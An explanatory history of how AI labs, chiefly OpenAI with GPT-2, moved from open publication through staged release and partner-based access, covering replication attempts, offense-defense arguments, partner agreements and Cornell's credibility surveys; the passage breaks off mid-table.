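# From staged release to structured access: how AI labs shared language models, 2019–2022

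## GPT-2 and the decision to withhold it

Between 2019 and 2022, several AI labs changed how they shared language models, which are programs that predict the next word of a text and can therefore also write text. Researchers had usually put such models online for anyone to download. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a model named GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It then released the model in four steps over nine months, which it called staged release. OpenAI did not offer the successor, GPT-3, for download. From 2020, customers could send text to the model and get text back, but the model itself stayed on OpenAI's servers. In 2022, Toby Shevlane of Oxford developed a theory of such arrangements and named them structured access.

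### Language models, weights and fine-tuning

A language model works with probabilities. From the opening of a text it computes, for every word in its vocabulary, how likely that word is to come next. (The units are really tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words; GPT-2 has 50,257 of them.) Multiplying these estimates along a text gives the probability of the text as a whole. For a text made of the tokens s₁ to sₙ, Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-2, start from the standard formula

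p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given".

A program that predicts the next token can also write text, through a procedure called sampling. The user supplies some opening words, called the prompt. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different continuations, some much better than others. OpenAI made its published GPT-2 samples with a variant called top-k sampling, which excludes very improbable tokens by drawing only from the k most likely ones.

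A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections inside a neural network. They start out random. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next word in real texts, and after each prediction it adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more probable. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, his Oxford thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane explains that researchers publish a model by uploading a file of code that defines the structure of the network, along with a very long list of numbers. For the largest GPT-2, that list has about 1.5 billion entries.

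Training a language model is slow and expensive, but it only has to happen once. The first GPT, which OpenAI published in June 2018, took a month to train on eight graphics processors. Adapting a finished model is far cheaper. In fine-tuning, a developer continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as customer questions with their answers, until the model does a particular job well. When Google published its language model BERT in November 2018, Devlin and Chang (2018) wrote in *Open Sourcing BERT* that anyone could now train a state-of-the-art question-answering system in about 30 minutes on one of Google's rented AI chips, or in a few hours on a single graphics processor.

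Anyone who has the weights therefore gets the expensive part for free and can add the cheap part themselves, including for purposes the developer would have refused. The developer cannot take the weights back, because people who have downloaded them can copy, alter and share them, and every copy runs without the developer's servers or consent. Shevlane points out that a laboratory that uploads its model in the ordinary way also cannot monitor how people use it or intervene. A laboratory that withholds a model can still publish it later.

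### How researchers shared models before 2019

Before GPT-2, machine-learning researchers published short papers at a few prestigious conferences and uploaded the code to GitHub. Reviewers looked kindly on papers that linked to code. Where training was too expensive for readers to repeat, Shevlane writes, researchers were generally expected to upload the trained model too, so that others could check its performance and build on it. They had no right to control what others did with the work and could only ask for a citation. Norms for sharing data were looser, and Google and Facebook both kept some in-house datasets private. These norms did not specifically address risks to society, and Shevlane knew of no attempt before 2019 to reorganise them around such risks.

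OpenAI had followed the custom of releasing trained models when it published the first GPT, saying that this would spare others the month of computing needed to train it. Google's release of BERT, three months before GPT-2, included the trained models, the source code and the code for repeating the training. The day after OpenAI announced that it would withhold GPT-2, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, called the decision "unusual" in a community that is "usually extremely open" about its trained models. Howard was part of that community, and the first GPT had extended his method of fine-tuning.

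### OpenAI and its Charter

OpenAI had more reason than most labs to share its work. It started in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, and said in its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its aim was artificial general intelligence, which it later defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and it wanted the benefits spread widely.

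However, on an early version of its mission page, from when it had 60 staff, OpenAI promised not to keep information private for private benefit, but added that in the long term it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". It made the point more firmly in its 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles. OpenAI committed itself to providing public goods, which "today" included publishing most of its research, but said it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety, policy and standards research would matter more.

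The Charter sentence is decent evidence that OpenAI did not invent the safety rationale for the occasion, though it does not show that GPT-2 was dangerous. On 11 March 2019, less than a month after the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI moved most of its staff, around 100 people, into a new "capped-profit" company, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). It expected to need billions of dollars, largely for computing. The non-profit's board kept control, but OpenAI now had investors, which gave it a reason other than safety to keep a valuable model to itself.

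### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of the first GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and much more training text. The first GPT was trained on a few thousand books, about 5GB of text. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues built a new dataset named WebText. They wanted varied text of reasonable quality without having to read it all themselves, so they relied on users of the discussion site Reddit, collecting only web pages linked from posts with at least 3 "karma", the site's score for approval by other users. After removing duplicates and cleaning the data, they had slightly over 8 million documents and 40GB of text. They left out Wikipedia because many standard tests draw on it. The model was trained only to predict the next word.

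The team trained four models of different sizes, but the published parameter counts for the three smaller ones differ. Documents from the first months give 117 million, 345 million and 762 million, while later ones, such as OpenAI's August 2019 update, give 124 million, 355 million and 774 million. OpenAI explained that its original counts "were wrong due to an error", so the later figures are the ones to use. The table shows both sets of figures, with two of the scores that Radford and colleagues reported. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when doing so requires a good deal of context. In the Children's Book Test, the model picks a missing word, here a common noun, from ten candidates.

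| Parameters (corrected) | Parameters in early documents | LAMBADA, correct | Children's Book Test, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 117 million | 46.0% | 87.7% |
| 355 million | 345 million | 55.5% | 92.4% |
| 774 million | 762 million | 60.1% | 93.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 1,542 million | 63.2% | 93.3% |

Scores on these two tests rose with model size, but by less at each step, and on the second test the largest model did no better than the one half its size. Neither test measures how convincing the model's own writing is, so the results are weak evidence about risk. They do suggest that ability rose gradually across the four models, with no sharp jump separating the harmless ones from the dangerous one.

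At first, "GPT-2" meant only the largest model, so OpenAI could offer the smallest for download while writing that it had "not yet released GPT-2 itself". The name later covered all four. The smallest was equivalent in design to the first GPT, and the second smallest to the largest BERT, so models of both sizes were public before February 2019. The second pair were less alike than their sizes suggest, because Google had trained BERT to fill in hidden words in the middle of a sentence, whereas GPT-2 continues a text from where it stops.

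OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about 50% of the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*. The model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. At its best, it stayed coherent for a page or more and matched the style of the text it was continuing. Its failures included repeating itself, changing the subject for no reason, and describing fires burning under water. OpenAI said it had chosen the published samples by hand but thought them "not too unrepresentative".

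At that success rate, someone who reads the output and throws away the failures needs about two tries to get a decent page on a popular subject, but someone who posts thousands of messages without reading them would publish a lot of nonsense.

Radford and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 could do other jobs with no training for them, a setting known as zero-shot. On seven of eight standard tests of next-word prediction it beat the previous record without having trained on the data in question. On practical tasks the results were much weaker:

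- For reading comprehension it scored 55 on a scale where people score about 89, as good as or better than three of four comparison systems that had trained on over 127,000 sample questions.
- For summaries, which the researchers prompted by adding "TL;DR:" after an article, it barely beat a choice of three random sentences from the article.
- It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. The smallest model did not get past 1%.
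- From French into English it scored 11.5 on the usual measure of translation quality, against 33.5 for the best system that had likewise learned without translated examples. The surprise was that it could translate at all, because the team had tried to strip foreign-language pages out of WebText.

Radford and colleagues judged this performance "still far from use-able" for practical applications. GPT-2 was a poor assistant but wrote fluently, and the worry was about its fluency. OpenAI's team said, in a notice reproduced by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, that models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction" and that the team did not support uses in which the text has to be true. This limitation would hardly hinder someone writing fake news. GPT-2 is modest by present standards. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the cost of training a model of its class from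 scratch at around $20.

### The announcement of 14 February 2019

OpenAI published the paper, the 124-million-parameter model and the code for sampling from it. It held back the weights of the three larger models, the WebText dataset and the training code. The reason it gave was concern that people would use large language models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and it named four misuses that it could imagine:

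- generating misleading news articles;
- impersonating other people online;
- automating the production of abusive or fake posts for social media;
- automating the production of spam and phishing messages, the kind that trick people into giving away passwords or money.

People were already doing all four kinds of misuse by hand. OpenAI argued that language models, together with earlier progress on synthetic images, audio and video, were reducing the cost of producing fake content and running disinformation campaigns. It said the public would have to become more sceptical of online text, as it already had to be of images. Its one small demonstration of how far a user could steer the output was a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, which could write new reviews for a given star rating and product category. OpenAI had not measured how much the model would help a propagandist or a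 spammer, and did not claim to have done so. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's later report on the episode, says that OpenAI had been unsure at the time how best to characterise the risks of disinformation.

Withholding GPT-2 was difficult to justify as a way of preventing others from building it, because the paper explained how to do so. It gave the network's design and sizes, the rule for choosing web pages and the tools for extracting their text. Reproducing the model still required labour and computing time, but OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers had the technical capacity to do it and publish the results. It made the fairly modest claim that its strategy would initially limit the number of organisations that might do so and give the AI community more time to discuss the implications. It also considered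 the underlying techniques so central to AI research that nobody could control them without slowing the whole field, which is presumably why it published the ideas but withheld the weights.

Withholding the training code was probably the weakest of the measures, because once a model's weights are public, others can write tools to fine-tune it. An outside developer added a script to a copy of OpenAI's code repository, letting users fine-tune the 124-million-parameter model on any text they supply.

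OpenAI also hoped that GPT-2 would serve as a case study in publication norms, a purpose that depended less on how dangerous the model really was. It called the decision and its public discussion of it "an experiment", and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". But it believed that the AI community would eventually have to work out publication norms for certain areas of research; biotechnology and cybersecurity had been debating their own for years. It also asked governments to consider monitoring the spread and social effects of AI more systematically, so that later decisions could rest on better evidence.

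Researchers immediately disagreed about the decision. Some called it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). OpenAI had promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. When it did, in August, it had already released the 355-million-parameter model and was releasing the next larger one. It released the full model in November.

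## Staged release and the argument for it

In February 2019 OpenAI described its decision only as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and the public later. The policy at first looked to Shevlane like a partial release, in which the public would get only the small model. In May OpenAI updated its announcement and introduced the term staged release, which it defined as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". OpenAI wanted to give people time to study the models, discuss how they might affect society, and judge the effects of each release before the next one.

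The models in a family share a design and training data but differ in size, so OpenAI could publish a weaker version of the model it was worried about. Under staged release, anybody can download the weaker model, and the lab watches what they do with it. By contrast, a lab that withholds a model publishes nothing and sets no release date. A lab that delays a model publishes it all at once later and learns nothing from public use in the meantime. In a trial, the lab gives the full model to a few chosen users, so it learns about the full model, but only from people it picked. OpenAI could not take a model back once people had it, so at each step it controlled only whether and when to release the next one.

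### The four steps

Solaiman and colleagues give the months in an appendix to their report:

| Month (2019) | Parameters of the model released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The GPT-2 paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four models, part of the WebText dataset, a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release, a template contract for sharing models |
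| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report, a stronger detector |

The May release included about 250,000 samples for each model and sampling method, so researchers could study what the largest model wrote six months before they could run it.

OpenAI listed the factors it had considered in its May decision. It looked at how easily people of different skill could get coherent text out of each size of model, how much human work that took, and demonstrations such as the generator of fake Amazon reviews. It also considered signs of actual use, experts' guesses about uses that nobody could observe, demand for the models for good purposes, and advice from stakeholders. The remaining factor was how likely other groups were to build and publish an equivalent model, and how soon. OpenAI gave no weights or thresholds for these factors and said it was still uncertain about some of them. It concluded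 that the 355-million-parameter model was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the largest, and that many groups could already train something as capable.

In August OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model changed its mind, which was the closest it came to setting a rule for when to stop.

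### What the argument assumes

OpenAI never set the case out as a formal argument, but it seems to need five claims:

- Larger models are more dangerous than smaller ones.
- Experience with small models teaches something about large ones.
- People use the time gained.
- Publishing a model helps attackers more than it helps defenders.
- Nobody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.

The argument for staged release rests on several assumptions, and the consequences depend on which one is wrong. If size has little to do with danger, withholding the larger model protects nobody. If studying small models reveals nothing about large ones, releasing in stages is only a delay. If people waste the extra time, the harm arrives later but is no smaller, which is still worth something. If publication mostly helps defenders, the delay does damage. If someone else publishes an equivalent model,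 the delay ends regardless of what the lab does.

### Does danger grow with size?

OpenAI's fairly weak evidence in February was that larger models wrote coherent text more reliably. Better evidence came from researchers at Cornell, one of OpenAI's partners, who asked people to rate the credibility of the models' news stories. In November OpenAI reported average scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. About three quarters of the increase came with the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had released in August. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that withholding that model from August to November protected many people. Solaiman and colleagues add that the largest model's advantage came more from its best outputs than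 from its average ones, so a propagandist who picks the best of twenty drafts would have gained more from it than a spammer who posts them all.

Size is also a poor guide to the potential for misuse when models come from different families. In late May 2019 a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab, published Grover, a set of models similar to GPT-2 in design and size but trained on news articles to study machine-written fake news. Users could specify an article's headline and supposed web address, and needed fewer attempts than with GPT-2 to get something realistic. Participants in the team's tests rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. A model with fewer parameters than the largest GPT-2 could therefore be better suited to the misuse that worried OpenAI most, and Shevlane doubts that matching releases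 by parameter count was the right approach. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that it was unclear how to compare the misuse potential of two models with different strengths.

### What small models teach about large ones

Some lessons from smaller models carried over to larger ones. By August people were using the smaller GPT-2 models to complete computer code, correct grammar, write poetry and run games, and OpenAI reasonably expected larger models to be useful for the same kinds of tasks. OpenAI also tested the two largest models for bias about gender, race and religion and found no statistically significant difference between them.

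Other lessons from the smaller models would have been misleading. The largest model was more likely than the next largest to write in a non-Latin script, which the earlier test had not suggested. OpenAI's simple detector recognised text from the smallest model with 88% accuracy but text from the largest with 74%, so a lab that had tested only its smallest model would have overestimated how easy detection would be.

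The hardest thing to learn from a small model is whether people will misuse a larger one, because a spammer might ignore a weak model and take an interest only when a better one appears. OpenAI saw little sign of misuse after each step and took some comfort from this. But the lack of serious misuse of the 355-million-parameter model was a much weaker reason to continue than serious misuse would have been to stop.

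### Who used the time

OpenAI used the delay to research detection and watch online forums for signs of misuse. In March 2019 it held a discussion of publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and research groups, and in June the two began a joint project on the subject. Outside researchers also worked on detection. Gehrmann and colleagues, for example, built a tool that highlights suspiciously predictable words, and it raised untrained people's success at spotting machine-written text from 54% to 72%. It is hard to know how much of this work depended on the delay, since the publicity around GPT-2 would probably have attracted researchers anyway.

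However, researchers who want to defend against a model usually want to have it. Rowan Zellers, the lead author of the Grover work, complained in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019) that OpenAI had shown journalists its most capable model while researchers got a demonstration of a weaker one. According to Shevlane, many researchers objected on similar grounds. OpenAI put limiting the spread of GPT-2 ahead of giving researchers access when the two conflicted, and it relied more on its own monitoring than on theirs.

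Zellers and his team tried a different compromise, publishing the smaller Grover models and sending the largest to more than 30 teams of researchers who asked for it by email. This was a rather weak security measure. Zellers told Shevlane that he would search for the person's name on Google, and that a university address probably helped. He also found the vetting time-consuming and disliked that his own team had made up the rules. OpenAI went to the other extreme and negotiated a separate agreement with each organisation, which took a long time and produced four partners.

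OpenAI had also hoped that the public would use the nine months to become a little more skeptical of what it read. OpenAI offered no evidence that this happened, and it is hard to see what would count as evidence.

### Attackers and defenders

Zellers also disagreed with OpenAI about the danger, because he thought the models of 2019 wrote too badly and needed too much human steering to do serious damage. He argued that a well-funded adversary would train its own model, since the largest Grover cost only $35,000 to train, and that defenders needed strong models to study, as security researchers study attacks. A detector built from Grover distinguished Grover's articles from human ones with 92 to 97% accuracy, depending on what Zellers's team assumed about the adversary. Richard Socher, the chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, also favoured openness, but his reasons changed.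 He first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he wrote that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, traced these arguments to computer security and asked whether they still hold for AI. Their framework compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Dafoe, then at Oxford, had commented on a draft of OpenAI's February announcement.

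Attackers benefit from published research to the extent that they can use the knowledge and could not have got it some other way. Those who benefit most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into the zone depends on what the lab publishes. A new idea matters most to skilled groups who were already close to finding it. Code matters to less skilled people, because experts can work it out from the paper. Weights matter to people who cannot afford to train the model. By publishing the paper and withholding the weights, OpenAI was therefore mainly denying GPT-2 to those without much money or skill. Solaiman and colleagues likewise expected staged release to affect mostly low- and mid-level attackers, not states.

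Defenders benefit under the same two conditions, but their gain also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists, and how easily it can be spread. The maker of a flawed program can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet, which removes the flaw completely. Many uses of AI instead exploit ordinary social habits. In one case that Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no patch can change and people would not want to give up. Researchers could warn the public to trust text less, but then people would also trust true information less.

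Automatic detection would help, but Shevlane and Dafoe see problems with it. Attackers can run their own output through a public detector and keep only what passes, and Zellers's team had found that the articles that passed were harder to detect. Somebody also has to pay for the detector, run it and deal with false alarms. The defenders are often companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and so are the least likely to need someone else's publication.

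Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They based this on reasoning and comparison with other fields, and did not measure any misuse. They left out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, so research might still be worth publishing even if doing so reduces security.

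The evidence on detecting GPT-2's output supports the case for staged release. Zellers held that the best defence against a text generator was the generator itself, but OpenAI's strongest detector was built on RoBERTa, a language model that does not generate text, and it did better than a detector built on a GPT-2 model of equal capacity. It needed only samples of GPT-2's output, which can be published without the weights. Other defensive research does need the weights, notably any study of what happens when extremists fine-tune the model. It seems plausible that releasing the full GPT-2 in February would have helped attackers more than defenders, but nobody has shown this.

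### Would others publish first?

Critics attacked this assumption most often, and OpenAI had reason to worry about it too. In January 2019, Google researchers writing about a related model design listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that he and his colleagues took this as a sign that others were close behind, and that they wanted to frame the issue before Google did.

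Shevlane argues that a scientific field is badly suited to this sort of coordination. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted over 1,000 papers in 2020 from nearly 500 organisations. More than half the papers at such conferences come from universities, which have little power to stop their researchers from publishing. Researchers build careers on publishing, and because progress comes in small steps, most of the techniques for copying a model are already in print. GPT-2 was also fairly cheap to copy. Someone with the paper needed code, text from the web, and $25,000 to $50,000 worth of computing.

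By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. There may have been others, because OpenAI found such conversations awkward, since they involved private systems and it was often unclear whom to ask. The chip maker NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2-type model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI could still say that nobody had released a model as large as its own. Hugging Face had published a conversational system based on GPT-2 but decided not to release the large version. The start-up AI21 Labs had released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, and pointed out that this was equivalent in size to the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. Zellers and the rest of the Grover team had also kept their largest models off the internet. Zellers thought the danger was slight, but he had heard other researchers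 call such models dangerous and worried that a full release would "rub people the wrong way". This is decent evidence that OpenAI's policy had some force as a norm, since Zellers followed part of it even though he thought it was mistaken. The companies' restraint is harder to interpret, because companies have commercial reasons to keep models private.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first person to threaten the plan openly. On 6 June 2019 he announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) that he had replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter model and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. The project took him about 200 hours and cost him 600 to 800 euros. He had never used this kind of neural network before. He estimated that OpenAI's published code was about 80% of what he needed, and he wrote the rest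 himself. Google supplied the computing, which he valued at around $43,000, through a programme that lends its specialised chips to researchers free of charge. When Leahy told the programme's staff that he would have to give up because he lacked a large enough machine, they found him one.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the model had made it more attractive to Leahy, who suspected the company of hoarding information. He told Shevlane that putting something off limits makes it "more enticing". Critics rarely made this point in 2019, but it is a real drawback of announcements like OpenAI's, because ambitious students can learn from them which model is worth copying.

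He also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day was on a call with Jack Clark, its head of policy, and some of the GPT-2 researchers. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than the February post had, including Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy found this informative but still intended to publish. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris said that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little harm. He worried that some later system would be dangerous, and that by then researchers needed to be used to taking their time, without their colleagues mocking them for it. Leahy did not want to become known as the first person to break that norm. On 13 June he announced that he would not release the model.

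By then Leahy knew, with help from OpenAI, that his copy was much weaker than the original. His *Addendum* (2019) compares their perplexities, which measure roughly how many words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On the LAMBADA test GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his copy 109.47. He thought the copy was probably no more dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, though he believed he knew how to fix it. When he learned of the failure, he was at first inclined to publish anyway, since a weak copy posed little threat. The episode is good evidence that a stranger can be persuaded not to release a model, at least one who has publicly asked people to persuade him. It is less conclusive about whether he would have withheld a working copy, although he made his decision mostly for reasons that did not depend on the model's quality.

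**OpenGPT-2.** Two master's students at Brown University did publish their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues made it available for download on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model (*OpenGPT-2*, 2019). The students had no previous experience with language models, and wanted to show that delaying release fails if copying is this easy. They valued the computing at about $50,000, and Google again provided it. Shevlane judged from the scores that their model was generally slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second largest. Gokaslan thought Google had a commercial motive, because it wanted to see many papers on large models that ran on its own chips.

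Two details make this case worse for OpenAI. The students started from the training code that Grover's team had put online, so Zellers's decision to hold back his largest model was less of a safeguard than it seemed. They had also repeatedly emailed OpenAI's GPT-2 researchers with technical questions and got no reply, while Leahy, who had issued a public ultimatum, got a call within a day. The students had not told OpenAI's policy team of their plans, but a reply to one of those emails might have started the same conversation. They also published their substitute for WebText, the dataset OpenAI had withheld. According to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month four years later.

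In September Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that let users choose the style of the text, such as that of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. Its researchers asked users not to promote violence or hate with it, but admitted that the request had no legal force. They argued that release would let others reproduce their results and build defences, and that scientists policing themselves would not be enough to prevent misuse. They had consulted the Partnership on AI, but not OpenAI. The same month, Grover's team released its largest model, reasoning that similar models were now available.

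Shevlane calls staged release a "partial success". He estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded something similar to the full GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the full model for nearly nine months, and for the last two and a half, after the Brown release, people could get a near-equivalent elsewhere.

It is unclear how much of the delay came from cooperation. Leahy did most of his work in two months, and Grover's team needed less, so a capable group that set out in February to publish a full copy could have done so by early summer. No full copy was public by then. Several groups held back, which contributed to the delay, but the main reason may be that few people with $40,000 to spend on computing wanted to spend it on copying the model.

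Shevlane and Dafoe would not have let the prospect of replication influence the decision at all. They argue that researchers should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise each lab reasons that another will publish soon, all of them publish, and the prediction comes true. OpenAI did count replication among its reasons for releasing the 355-million-parameter model in May. Considering replication seems right for predicting the effects of a particular release, because releasing a model that anyone can already get does little extra harm. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule makes more sense as a way of building a norm. Essentially the same argument persuaded Leahy, but labs that follow the rule give up the benefits of publishing while others do not.

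### Why OpenAI finished the plan

When OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, it acknowledged that others had published larger models since August. It had still kept to its original plan "to provide the community with a test case of a full staged release process", which it hoped would help developers of more powerful models. The senior OpenAI member who spoke to Shevlane admitted that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision.

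The stated reason differs from the one in February, which was to make misuse harder, but it also goes back to the original decision, which OpenAI had called an experiment. The same person told Shevlane that norms had to start changing "now, when it will seem like a big joke", or they would not be ready in five years, when they mattered. On that view, a model that turns out to be fairly harmless is a good one to practise on.

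The test was incomplete, however. OpenAI practiced publishing, monitoring, reporting and consulting, but it never had to halt the releases, because none of its findings between the steps was alarming enough. By September, a worrying result about the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have made little difference, because CTRL was already online.

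## Research by outside partners

Under staged release, OpenAI had to decide at each step whether to publish a larger model, while outsiders could study only the smaller ones it had already published. To get outside evidence on the larger models, OpenAI gave a few research groups access to them before release, which it called partnership-based sharing. In August 2019, when it published the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI named four partners that were studying both that model and the unreleased full model. OpenAI said their findings would influence its later decisions.

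### The agreement

A partner could sign a non-commercial legal agreement and receive the model itself, or use a "secure sampling interface" that returned only text in response to researchers' prompts. OpenAI could also combine the two approaches.

The kind of access partners have limits the research they can do. They need a model's weights to fine-tune it and test the result. An interface only lets them read the model's output, but it gives them no weights to leak. The interface was enough for Cornell University, which wanted to know whether people believed GPT-2's text. Two other partners were studying fine-tuned versions, so they needed weights, though not necessarily those of the largest model.

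Solaiman and colleagues summarise the agreement in an appendix to their report:

- The partner got a free licence to use the model for its own research on language processing, and could not pass it on to anyone else.
- It could use the model only for purposes listed in an exhibit written for that partner. It could not use the model commercially or publish derivative works (presumably including fine-tuned versions) without permission.
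- It updated OpenAI on its research every four weeks and wrote a report at the end.
- It sent OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.
- OpenAI's liability was very limited and the partner's was unlimited.
- The agreement ended automatically after the evaluation period, and either side could end it earlier with 30 days' notice.

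The publishing clause matters most in judging how far to trust the results, because OpenAI decided what counted as "safety grounds", a term it did not define in its summary. The liability clause may have taken the most time to negotiate, since a university that signed accepted unlimited liability in exchange for free use of the model, and lawyers tend to scrutinize such terms. Solaiman and colleagues mention "extensive negotiation" and thank prospective partners whether or not they signed, which suggests that some did not.

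OpenAI published a generic version of the contract for other organisations to reuse. However, it concluded from the same negotiations that nobody could standardise model sharing, so the template was mainly a starting point.

### The four partners

| Partner | Question | What OpenAI's November 2019 report contained |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell University | Do people believe disinformation written by language models? | Results of two studies |
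| Middlebury Institute of International Studies, Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism | How could terrorists and extremists misuse GPT-2 online? | A first research report |
| University of Oregon | What biases does GPT-2 have? | A description of tests in development |
| University of Texas at Austin | Can statistical methods detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning, and do detectors for one model work on others? | The question only |

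Only two of the four partners therefore had published results that could have influenced the final release.

### Cornell's hand-picked stories

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, and Miles McCain, the founder of the group Politiwatch, imagined a disinformation campaign in which a person writes the false opening of a news story and GPT-2 writes the rest. They described their first test in *Foreign Affairs*, in an article that the magazine Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They gave the 355-million-parameter model, which was already public, the first two paragraphs of a *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. The model wrote 20 continuations, and Kreps and McCain chose the three most convincing.

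About 500 people then read the opening, followed by either one of the three continuations or the rest of the real article. Of those who read the real article, 83% called it credible, compared with 72% for the most successful continuation and 58% for the least successful. About a quarter of the real article's readers said they would share it on social media, and the proportion for the least credible continuation was statistically indistinguishable.

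The three chosen texts were not very good, but most readers of each one found it credible. In the methods *Appendix* (2020) to their later paper, the researchers explain that they screened out stories that had bad grammar, stated false facts or wandered off the subject. There were many of these, including a story about North Korea that turned into a passage about Easter cakes and chocolate chip pancakes. Some errors remained in the chosen texts. One made a congressman the chairman of a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", which does not exist. Another gave DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father.

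The survey is decent evidence that people do not read the news very carefully, and weaker evidence about the danger of GPT-2. All the readers started with two genuine paragraphs from the *Times*, which must have made what followed somewhat more believable. With around 125 readers in each group, each percentage has a margin of error of seven or eight points. More importantly, the survey did not include a fake story written by a person, so it does not show how GPT-2 compares with a hired writer, which is what a propagandist would need to know when choosing between them.

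Kreps and McCain repeated the exercise with the two larger models over the summer, with about 500 people for each. OpenAI reported the results in two different ways, which are easy to confuse. In August it gave 72% for GPT-2 and 83% for the *Times*. In November, Solaiman and colleagues gave about 66% for the 355-million-parameter model and about 75% for the two larger ones. The figures fit together as follows:

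| What people read after the opening | Share who found it credible |
|---|---|
| The real article, first survey | 83% |
| The most credible of three texts, 355 million parameters | 72% |
| The least credible of the three | 58% |
| Hand-picked texts overall, 355 million parameters | about 66% |
| Hand-picked texts, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters | about 75% |

The August figure was the highest of the three results, and OpenAI indicated that it came from a single group of readers by writing "in one cohort". The November figure seems to be the average across the three texts, which would put the remaining text at about 68%. OpenAI quoted the August figure in the post where it said the results made it more cautious.

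The increase from 66% to 75% is also somewhat hard to interpret because Kreps and McCain tested each model in a separate survey, on a different date and with different respondents. They made the test harder after the first survey by sometimes giving the larger models only one sentence to continue. The larger models were probably better, since they did at least as well on a harder task, but it is unclear from the surveys by how much. The hand-picked outputs cannot be used to estimate how often a model failed, because the researchers had discarded the failures.

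### The automated pipeline

The second study, in October 2019, dealt with that problem by removing the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of the same *Times* article. A short program named StoryCleaner deleted advertisements, newsletter sign-ups and unfinished final sentences, but did not reject any story for poor quality. About 200 people per model each read a different story. They rated how believable, accurate and clear it was on scales from 1 to 4, and the researchers combined the three ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

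| Parameters | Average credibility score | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
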